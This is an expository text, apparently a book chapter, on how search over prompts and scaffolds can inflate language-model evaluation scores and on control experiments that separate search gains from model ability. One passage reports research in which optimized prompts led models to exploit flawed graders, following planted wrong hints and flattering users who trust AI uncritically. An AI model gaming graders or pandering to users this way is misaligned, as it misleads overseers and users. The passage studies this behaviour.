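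Picking the best of several real prompts usually inflates the score less than picking the best of as many random guesses would. Li and Long tested 64 prompts for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. When they picked the best prompt on 64 questions, its score was too high by an average of 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for another, while the theoretical maximum was 18. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so 64 of them count as far fewer independent attempts. Some prompts are also better than others, so part of the best prompt's lead is real.

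The inflation can still be large when a search keeps reusing a small set of items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 items for choosing between versions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

Chance can account for an entire reported gain. In a test on classifying online comments, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found that the best of 36 prompts beat the original by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the 36 had actually been better than the original, the best would still have scored 0.027 higher by chance.

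### Few-shot learning with many examples

Around 2020, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 became known for *few-shot learning*, or picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. But researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well the models did without those extra examples.

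"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of facts, such as people's birthplaces. Each kind had about 12 possible prompt wordings, and the paper tried two methods of choosing one using only five solved examples. The first hid each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four. The second measured how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it.

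Neither method worked well. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompts using held-out examples, as earlier researchers had done, and the prompts the two methods chose scored 5 to 7 points lower. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, the first method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using more examples, up to 40, did not consistently improve results for the smaller models.

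This problem differs from that of the lucky prompt among 1,000 guessers, because many of the best wordings probably were better and would have stayed better on new facts. Part of their lead may have been luck, since each accuracy figure came from about 120 test items. But the main error was claiming that the models needed only a few examples, when the choice of prompt depended on many more. Choosing among 12 wordings adds less than 4 bits of information for each kind of fact, but it raised the score by several points.

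Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers count every example that influenced any of their choices and report every prompt they considered. One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI image model with a high reported "zero-shot" score, meaning that it had seen no examples of the task. Perez and colleagues found from its published code that the developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone added 5% to its accuracy.

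In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze replied that good results are possible without extra examples for tuning. Their method, PET, did well under this restriction when configured correctly. But PET also trains the model's weights on the few examples it is given, so its success does not justify the earlier scores of frozen models.

### What held-out items rule out

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) shows how much memorized answers can inflate a score when a test has no held-out items. Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to improve prompts for smaller models. In one experiment, accuracy on the test was 95.3% when GPT-5 had seen the test examples while writing the prompt, and 73.4% when it had not. In their main experiments, which kept the test separate, prompts that gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation items gained 5.2 on the test.

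Counting bits can sometimes rule out memorized answers without testing on new items. A 100-token prompt holds at most about 1,560 bits, so it can't contain the answers to 5,000 four-option items, which take 10,000 bits. This method rarely helps with soft prompts, because 20 vectors at 4,500 bits each could hold about 45,000 answers, more than most tests contain.

A bit count can't show whether the search supplied a general method, and neither can held-out items. Storing answers to four-option items takes 2 bits per item, but a rule takes the same number of bits however many items it answers.

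The adversarial programs for handwritten digits had more than enough room to store all their training labels, about 200,000 bits, but stored labels can't explain why the programs also worked on new digits. Searches can also pick up simpler patterns, such as which answers are most common, and these carry over to held-out items.

A test is stricter when its held-out items cover different topics from those used in the search. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks to improve an AI research agent's prompts. The final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which had come up in the search. The agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The new prompts can't have contained facts about the test topics, but they could have given the agent a better research method. To find out whether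 they did, a tester would have to compare the content of the prompts with what the agent could already do.

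## Searching for prompts, examples and scaffolds on trained models

These search methods all leave the model's weights unchanged, but the kind of prompt they produce depends on how they search. Some swap single tokens and produce unreadable strings. Others have a language model write new instructions, or they select which solved examples to show. The newest methods rewrite the whole scaffold.

### Swapping tokens and rewriting instructions

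Gradient descent can't improve a hard prompt in small steps as it does a soft one, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Gradient-guided token replacement* gets around this by using gradients only to suggest which swaps to try:

1. Start with a string of, say, 20 tokens and measure the model's error on some training items.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how the error would change if any other token stood in any of the 20 positions.
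3. Take a few hundred of the most promising swaps, run the model with each, and keep the one that lowers the error most.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling or the budget runs out.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about a million possible swaps at each step, so testing them all would be far too slow. The method requires access to the weights and does not favour readable text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that machine-optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data.

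OPRO, a method from 2023, instead uses a language model to write candidate prompts. The model's input contains a list of earlier prompts with their scores, a few training examples, and a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones. The tester scores the new prompts, updates the list and runs the model again. The resulting prompts are usually readable, but the only feedback on each prompt is a score, such as 55 or 61, with no explanation of why one did better.

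### One round of GEPA

A later method, GEPA, shows the writer what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training items into a feedback set and a selection set and start from one plain prompt. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool. For every item in the selection set, GEPA notes which prompts score best on it. It drops any prompt that another one outclasses across the board, then draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many items.
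2. Run the system with this prompt on a small batch of feedback items. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score, and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Give all of this to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
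5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA's first step, choosing which prompt to build on, is unusual. Suppose the selection set has four items. Prompt A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. C is dropped because A solves everything C does and one item more. A is best on three items and B on one, so the next round starts from A with 75% probability and from B with 25%. A search that always built on the prompt with the best average would never build on B, the only prompt that solves the fourth item. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA gained 12.4 points with its own selection rule and 6.1 when it always chose the prompt with the best average.

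Agrawal and colleagues tested the full method on six tasks, including competition mathematics and questions whose answers are spread over several documents. The average held-out score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. On Qwen3 8B, the searches took 1,839 to 7,051 trials per task, where a trial is one attempt at one item. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, used 24,000 trials per task and averaged 48.9, but it beat GEPA on the competition problems by 38% to 32%.

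GEPA used most of its trials to compare candidate prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 trials on feedback items to reach its best prompts, because each trial returns text as well as a score. The limits on what a tester can convey by choosing among ready-made prompts therefore don't apply, because the prompt writer sees the training items and can copy anything from them into the prompt.

Other researchers have measured smaller gains in some tests. Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, ran GEPA with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four programming benchmarks and measured net gains of 2.2 to 7.4 points. On a benchmark of database queries, GEPA's accepted rewrites fixed only about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one they broke. Their own method, HERO, also shows the writer successful attempts to help it preserve what works. It fixed about three wrong answers for every right one it broke, and gained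 4.2 to 11.5 points across the four benchmarks.

### Choosing the examples

A search can choose which solved examples to show, and in what order, instead of rewriting the instructions. The order can also change a model's answers, so each ordering is a separate candidate. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chess benchmark for comparing search methods. Its training set has 559 puzzles, which gives about 174 million ways to pick three examples in order.

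The simplest method they tested, BootstrapFewShot, runs the model on the training items and turns some of the model's correct outputs into examples. A variant, BootstrapRandomSearch, tries random sets of such examples and keeps the set that scores best on validation items. MIPROv2 also has a language model propose instructions, and uses a statistical model of past scores to choose which combination of instructions and examples to test next. SIMBA runs the model several times on the same items, compares its successes with its failures, and adds either a written rule or a successful output to the prompt.

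Examples made this way contain only answers that the model has already produced at least once. The search still adds some information, because the grader's scores determine which answers are kept, but it is much less likely than a set of expert solutions to teach the model a new method.

### When each model gets its own prompt

Most public benchmarks give every model the same prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to the rankings when each model gets a prompt optimized for it. They used five models from 2024, which they did not name, and eight datasets. Three were public, and five came from the software company SAP, with tasks such as answering questions about product documentation and extracting data from delivery notes. The optimizer TextGrad rewrote the instructions for each model, with GPT-4o as its critic. On the public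 datasets, they also used a version of MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, to choose examples.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the models' rankings before and after the search agree. It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and 0 if as many pairs of models swap places as keep their order. Tau averaged 0.23 when the search changed only the instructions and 0.36 when it also chose examples. It varied widely between tasks, from 0.95 for sorting requests to −0.40 for advising customers about products.

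The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and moved from joint third to first. Another model improved from 24.6% to 73.1% on the delivery notes.

Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. All five models started within 4.3 points on GSM8K, and with 300 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, and for one SAP dataset of 56 items, the test set included the items used in the search. But noise can't explain rises of nearly 12 and 48 points.

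Their printed examples suggest a different explanation. The GSM8K grader took the last number in a response as the answer. In one problem, the smallest model correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended by saying this was the number "after 10 years", so the grader recorded 10. The optimized prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end. On the delivery notes, the other model had been returning empty values where it should have filled in data. At least in the tree problem, the new prompt made the answer easier for the grader to find but did not improve the model's arithmetic.

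There are good reasons to tune the prompt to each model. Using the same prompt for every model is unfair because it favours whichever model happens to suit its wording and format. Companies that build products on a model will also usually tune their prompts, so the tuned score is closer to the performance they will get.

The trouble is that a separate search for each model can be just as partial. Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers on eight models, all starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. These are the results for three of the models, as the percentage of 559 held-out puzzles solved, averaged over three runs:

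| Model | Original prompt | BootstrapFewShot | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 23.2 | 31.5 | No better prompt found |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

With the original prompt, Flash Lite is last. With BootstrapFewShot, it leads Luna by nine points, and with GEPA it trails Luna by more than four. The ranking now depends on the optimizer as much as it did on the prompt. If each model gets its best optimizer, Flash Lite comes first, but its lead over Muse Spark is about as large as the variation between runs.

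Part of the benefit may be available without any search. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reran the HELM leaderboard on six models, keeping the test items out of the prompt search. Optimized prompts significantly raised the pooled scores, but so did a fixed prompt that asked every model to reason step by step. A tester can report the shared-prompt score and the tuned score, with the same search budget for every model, so readers can see how much of a model's lead depends on tuning.

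### Gains without better instructions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Strings from the Library of Babel* that the best-performing prompt need not explain anything about the task. They had models classify short texts, such as film reviews, after seeing one solved example. A *separator*, typically the word "Answer:", stood between the text and its label. The researchers replaced it with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, tried 160 such strings on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on other examples.

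With GPT-2 Large, the average accuracy over nine tasks was:

- 50.5% with "Answer:"
- 46.9% with a random string that nobody had selected
- 62.3% with the best of 160 random strings
- 62.0% with the best prompt from OPRO, which also wrote 160 candidates

Nearly all of OPRO's gain in this experiment therefore came from trying many strings and keeping the best, not from having a language model write them. Across eight models, random strings scored within about 1% of OPRO and similar methods. The gain held up on separate test examples, so it wasn't just luck that some meaningless strings helped a particular model on a particular task.

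The models in that experiment, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, were much worse at following instructions than current models, so good instructions may matter more now. But *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports a similar effect from deleting tokens from solved examples until they read like gibberish. The pruned examples matched or beat leading prompt optimizers on classification and mathematical reasoning.

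A prompt can also change a model's answers without making them better overall. In the test on online comments, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* reports that 31 of 36 prompts significantly changed the balance between missed toxic comments and false alarms for Google's Gemma 3 12B. None of them significantly improved accuracy when both kinds of error counted equally. Eleven of the 36 were controls, which show how much a change in strictness alone can affect results. Each was a one-line edit to the original prompt that changed only what the model should do when unsure.

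An optimized prompt sometimes beats these controls. In a version of the test with six languages, a GEPA prompt improved accuracy on Amharic comments by 6.1 points. It scored 5.1 points above the best one-line edit, with about as many false alarms.

### Prompts that work on only one model

The same study took four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma's performance on its weakest group of items and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over, and in three of the eight tests the prompt made performance significantly worse. The prompts had apparently corrected tendencies specific to Gemma.

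Agrawal and colleagues had more success transferring prompts between models. Prompts that GEPA found using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Lesort and colleagues' chess results fall in between. They tested optimized prompts on models they weren't developed on, in 49 combinations, and average accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. A prompt developed on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimizer had achieved on DeepSeek directly. But the prompt that had helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models less accurate.

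*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that gains from prompt optimization often fail to carry over to other benchmarks or models. It attributes these failures to certain kinds of edits suiting certain kinds of tasks, rather than to chance.

A prompt's gain on one model can be real even if it doesn't transfer to others. An instruction that corrects one model's formatting habit may be useless to every other model, but the ability it uncovers was already in the first. A prompt that spells out a method may help any model able to follow it, because the prompt supplies much of the solution. Transfer is therefore better evidence of what the prompt contains than of what the model could already do.

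Gains on one task may not extend to a similar one. Optimized prompts had raised three models' scores on chess puzzles. Lesort and colleagues then had these models play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of the models' moves.

### Searching over scaffolds

A search can vary far more in a scaffold than in a prompt, because a scaffold can store information, look things up and check the model's work. Recent papers often call scaffolds *harnesses*.

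In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, writes the scaffolds. It can read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold, which are stored in a folder. The agent reads whatever it finds useful and writes a new scaffold, then the system tests it and saves the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds. The scaffolds were much better when the agent could read the logs. On text classification, the typical candidate scored 50.0% on the search items when the agent had the logs, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

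One scaffold from this search finds similar solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and shows them to the model. It raised the average score of five models on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues had used only one of the five in the search, so this scaffold does transfer to other models. But part of the gain presumably comes from the collection, which contains methods the models may not have known.

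On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computer tasks, the same search produced a scaffold with which Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 37.6% of the tasks. With other teams' scaffolds, it completed between 13.9% and 35.5%. The much stronger Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 81.8%, with Meta-Harness at 76.4%. Each model's score varied by about 24 points depending on the scaffold, but the lowest Opus score was still about 20 points above the highest Haiku score.

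Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, arguing that the benchmark was too small to split and that other teams had done the same. They checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks. This would catch stored answers, but not general design choices that happened to suit these tasks, and with Haiku their scaffold beat the next-best one by about two tasks. When Lu, Ossowski and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 on their four programming benchmarks, it did slightly worse than the original prompt on two of them.

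Scaffolds can also put a small model ahead of a larger one. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write a program to check whether a move is legal, and revise it using error reports from the game. During play, the model has to try again whenever the program rejects its move. Writing and revising the program took 14.5 rounds on average, and the final programs allowed no illegal moves in tests on 145 text-based games.

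With code that only enforced the rules of each game, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. In 16 single-player games it averaged 0.745 out of 1, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the code. Flash still chose every move, so the result suggests that illegal moves had been hiding some of its playing skill. It does not show that Flash is the better player, because Pro had no such code.

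Lou and colleagues then had Flash write programs that choose the moves themselves, without any language model during play. The programs averaged 0.870 on the single-player games, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The lead is less clear than the averages suggest, because GPT-5.2 did better in five of the games and the programs in three, with the rest tied.

During the test, the model is absent from the four-link chain, and any skill the score measures is in the program. But Flash wrote that program, so the experiment shows that Flash can write good game-playing software when it gets feedback on up to 256 revisions. The test of GPT-5.2 measured a different capability, choosing good moves one at a time. GPT-5.2 had no chance to practise or write a program, so the two scores can't show which model is stronger. For someone assessing risks, a model that can build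 a tool for a task may matter as much as one that can do the task directly.

### Reading the winning prompt

When a search produces ordinary language or code, a tester can read the result to see where the gain came from. For example, GEPA's original prompt for one step of a document search was a single line asking for a search query. The optimized version explains a method, which is to work out which piece of information the first document lacks and search for that instead of repeating the question. It also includes an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago, which looks like a fact left over from a training question.

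*Leaked answers* are often easy to spot too. Lu, Ossowski and colleagues use an automatic filter to reject candidate prompts that copy training answers. In scaffold code, a table that matches particular questions to their answers stands out. But inspection can fail when prompts are long. In the HERO experiments, prompts from GEPA averaged about 2,000 tokens, but those from another method, ACE, averaged almost 36,000, and few testers will read that much closely.

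A prompt may also contain a *trick on the grader*. Researchers have run GEPA on tasks with deliberately flawed graders to see whether it would find prompts that exploit the flaws. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded the model for following it. In another, the grader rewarded agreement with a user's false beliefs, but only if the user tended to trust AI advice uncritically. The prompts that led the model to exploit these flaws often stated the strategy in plain English, for example by telling the model to check first how trusting the user was. Models that had learned to exploit the same flaws through reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete those instructions from the prompts, exploitation generally fell and performance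 on the intended task rose.

The deletions did not always remove the trick completely. One remaining line described the model as a logic engine designed to work with a grading script. This line did not tell the model to cheat, but it made the model copy the planted hints more often. Worked examples can also demonstrate a trick without stating it. And if a model already exploits a flaw with the original prompt, the search may never add the trick to the prompt, because doing so would bring little benefit.

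Pruned examples and strings from gradient-guided search are harder still, since there is nothing in them to understand. But even clear English can have effects a reader would not expect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt they found added harmless trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction about formatting the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

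Reading the prompt also cannot show whether the advice to search for the missing piece of information gave GPT-4.1 Mini a new method or only led it to use one it already had.

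## Control experiments: repeating the search on a model that knows nothing

A tester can use a *negative control* to learn something about where a gain came from without reading the prompt. Chemists, for example, check a test for lead by running it on pure water. If the test detects lead there, the reading comes from the equipment, which may also contribute to every other reading. For an optimized input, the tester repeats the search where the ability can't be present, usually on an untrained copy of the same network, and sees how high the score still gets.

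The control swaps in an untrained network and keeps everything else the same, including the labelled examples, the number of search steps, the grader and the held-out items. The tester has to run the search again rather than reuse the finished prompt, because a prompt fitted to one set of weights usually does nothing useful with another. If the new search brings the untrained network to 45% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the search can gain about 20 points from the labelled examples without a trained model. The untrained image networks that read nine digits out of ten were, in effect, a control of this kind.

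### The facts that BERT seemed to know

For language models, this work began as an attempt to find better prompts. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words. The LAMA benchmark tests BERT's factual knowledge by hiding the answer in sentences such as "Dante was born in Florence". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth and native language, with up to 1,000 facts for each. The paper that introduced LAMA used one handwritten prompt per relation and treated the resulting score as a minimum, since a better prompt might reveal more facts.

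Other researchers then searched for better prompts, using extra facts from the public database Wikidata. LPAQA collected phrases from text and paraphrased them, while AutoPrompt used gradients to choose replacement tokens. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) added OptiPrompt, which finds a soft prompt by gradient descent. BERT's average score rose from 31.1% with the handwritten prompts to 34.1% with LPAQA, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

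The facts used in the searches can help predict the test answers, even though none of those facts appear in the test. Researchers had assumed they couldn't, because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help in working out John Donne's. Zhong and colleagues checked this assumption by fitting two simple models to the search facts, without any language model. One always gave the most common answer for the relation, and it scored 17.3% on LAMA because some answers are very common. For example, 72% of the facts about continents have the answer "Antarctica".

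The other model, a Naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, and that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. On the "member of" relation it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer.

The search facts therefore contained patterns that a prompt could exploit. To test whether prompts did so, Zhong and colleagues repeated the searches on a BERT with random weights. On a slightly smaller version of the test, OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the facts right with the random network and 50.8% with the trained one. Nearly all the random network's correct answers came from prompts that made it give the same common answer every time.

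Another control randomized only the vectors that represent tokens and kept the trained layers in between. OptiPrompt reached 45.8% on the "member of" relation, far more than it could have by always predicting the most common answer, so the prompt probably encoded something like the football rule.

A fact can be both predictable and known, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 does not measure BERT's knowledge. For example, the Naive Bayes classifier correctly predicted that Jan van Krimpen's native language was Dutch, but BERT also gave that answer with the handwritten prompt, which was not fitted to any data.

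### What share of the gain was predictable

Zhong and colleagues therefore split the test facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if the Naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if either of two partly or fully randomized BERTs did after training on the search facts.

| Facts in the test | Handwritten prompts | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,546 easy facts, predictable from the search facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
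| 23,493 hard facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All 34,039 facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, predictable facts account for about 64% of OptiPrompt's gain over the handwritten prompts and about 83% of AutoPrompt's. Predictable facts make up 31% of the test, and OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on them, which adds about 10.6 points to its overall score. Its gain of 8.7 points on the other 69% adds about 6.0.

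Unlike the published averages, which weight every relation equally, the calculation weights every fact equally. Repeating it relation by relation, using the detailed results Zhong and colleagues published, raises the shares to about 71% and 86%.

Even these shares do not measure how much information the prompts supplied. They may be too high, because a better prompt may also have drawn out predictable facts that BERT had already learned. They may also be too low. A fact counts as hard only because three particular models failed to predict it, and the prompts may have captured patterns in the search facts that those models did not.

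Two relations allow a cleaner comparison, one linking countries or regions to their capitals and the other linking capitals back to them. The answers hardly ever repeat, so there are no patterns to exploit, and the Naive Bayes classifier scored only 0.3%. Handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, higher than the optimized prompts from AutoPrompt (58.0%) and OptiPrompt (59.6%). Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that a search has trouble finding them.

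Individual answers show both effects. When asked where the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King used to work, BERT answered "London" with LPAQA's prompt, "Montreal" with AutoPrompt's and "Ottawa", which is correct, with OptiPrompt's. London was the most common answer among the facts used in the search, so OptiPrompt's prompt probably drew on something BERT had learned in training. But AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's prompts both led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

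Later researchers tried to remove the advantage of common answers. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such tests, describes a dataset similar to LAMA in which all answers are equally common, and a method that leaves the subject out of the prompt and adjusts the output until every possible answer is equally likely. Leaving the subject out is also a useful check, because if a prompt produces "Antarctica" when it names no place, the answer can't depend on knowledge of the place.

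### When the search fails on the random model

AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random BERT. Taken alone, this result would suggest that AutoPrompt had learned nothing from the facts used in the search and that its whole score on the pretrained BERT reflected knowledge stored in that model.

The trained BERT's answers contradict this. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made the trained model give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One prompt, a string of words including "explorers" and "consecrated", made it answer "bishop" for every person whose position the test asked about. AutoPrompt's developers had tried to prevent this by rejecting prompts that contained proper nouns or correct answers. But a trained model associates "consecrated" with bishops, so the prompt did not need to contain the answer.

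A random BERT has no such associations. AutoPrompt can choose only from a fixed list of tokens, whose vectors are random in this network, while OptiPrompt can set its vectors to any values. Zhong and colleagues presume that AutoPrompt failed because the random network is harder to optimize. Most of the untrained image networks from 2018 were also hard to optimize until other researchers fixed their normalization layers. Hsu and Lai's fully random attention network had the same problem.

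So a high score on a random model is informative, but a low one may only mean that the search failed. A tester who gets a low score should check whether the search can ever succeed on an untrained network, for instance by trying a very easy task. This check is a *positive control*, as password-locked models are in tests of elicitation methods.

The Naive Bayes classifier avoids the problem, because fitting it only requires counting words. It also needs no access to the model's weights, so testers can use it with models that companies offer only online. In the LAMA study, it correctly predicted more facts than the random BERT did with its prompts.

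An untrained network is a poor control for searches that produce instructions in English. It can't follow them, so the search will fail whatever they contain. A partly trained version of the model would be a better control if it can follow instructions but does badly at the task. If the search raises its score nearly as much as the full model's, the instructions probably supply the method for doing the task.

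### How many random models are enough

One random network can score unusually high or low by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

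The test repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and counts how many, *k*, score at least as high as the trained one:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 networks, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.01.

The paper applies this to *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. Like an optimized prompt, a probe can learn the task from its training data. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialized BERTs.

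BERT's layers may still contain information about whether a review is positive. A review's words already carry much of that information, and enough of it survives a pass through random layers for a probe to use. The comparison with random networks shows only how much training added. Likewise, if a prompt search does equally well on a trained and an untrained model, the trained model may still have the ability being tested, but the result is no evidence of it.

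Random networks don't always score well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for interpretable features inside language models, repeated on random versions of three models. The search found none of 175 features in two of the random versions and 11 in the third.

### Labels that mean nothing

Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the task with one whose answers nobody could know. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this idea for probes that label words by part of speech. In their *control task*, each word gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No model can have learned these labels in training, but a probe can memorize them and apply them to the same words in new sentences.

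*Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

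The three probes score about equally well on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its high score is weak evidence that ELMo distinguishes nouns from verbs. Cutting the hidden units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the arbitrary labels harder to memorize.

Control tasks can also reveal a difference that a comparison with a random network does not show. A linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both (96.6% and 96.3%), which alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing. Individual words were harder for the probe to identify in ELMo's second layer, so it probably relied more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

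The same control would work for a prompt search. Suppose a search raises a model's score at sorting animal descriptions into mammals and non-mammals. The tester could label each species A or B by tossing a coin, run the search again, and test the resulting prompt on new descriptions of the same species. A score well above 50% would mean that the search can write an arbitrary list of species into the prompt, so it could have done the same with a list of mammals.

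However, a high score on the control task can come from the model as well as the search. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to a control task. Although a trained model can't know the random labels, it may be good at telling words apart and looking them up, as Llama 4 was when its system prompt listed 1,857 arbitrary rules.

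An even simpler control is to shuffle the labels. The tester randomly reassigns the correct answers among the questions and repeats the search. This breaks every link between question and answer, so a score above chance on held-out items points to a leak or a pattern in the answers themselves. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports a random-label control that found no such problem. A probe that told two kinds of input apart with at least 99% accuracy fell to about 48%, roughly chance, when trained on random labels.

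Shuffling the labels doesn't change how often each answer occurs, so on LAMA's continent facts, a search with shuffled labels could still find a prompt that always produces "Antarctica" and scores 72%. It could not learn that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, because shuffling breaks the link between a product's name and its maker. A tester who ran only this control would therefore detect the advantage from common answers but miss the advantage from names that reveal the answer.

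How to shuffle the labels depends on which shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognize positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position remains useful for prediction. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis.

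### An agent that does nothing

The simplest control is a *constant responder*, which gives the same answer to every question and needs no model or search. Any points it earns are due to the test's design rather than ability. On a multiple-choice test, it might always answer B. On a test for AI agents, the equivalent is an agent that does nothing.

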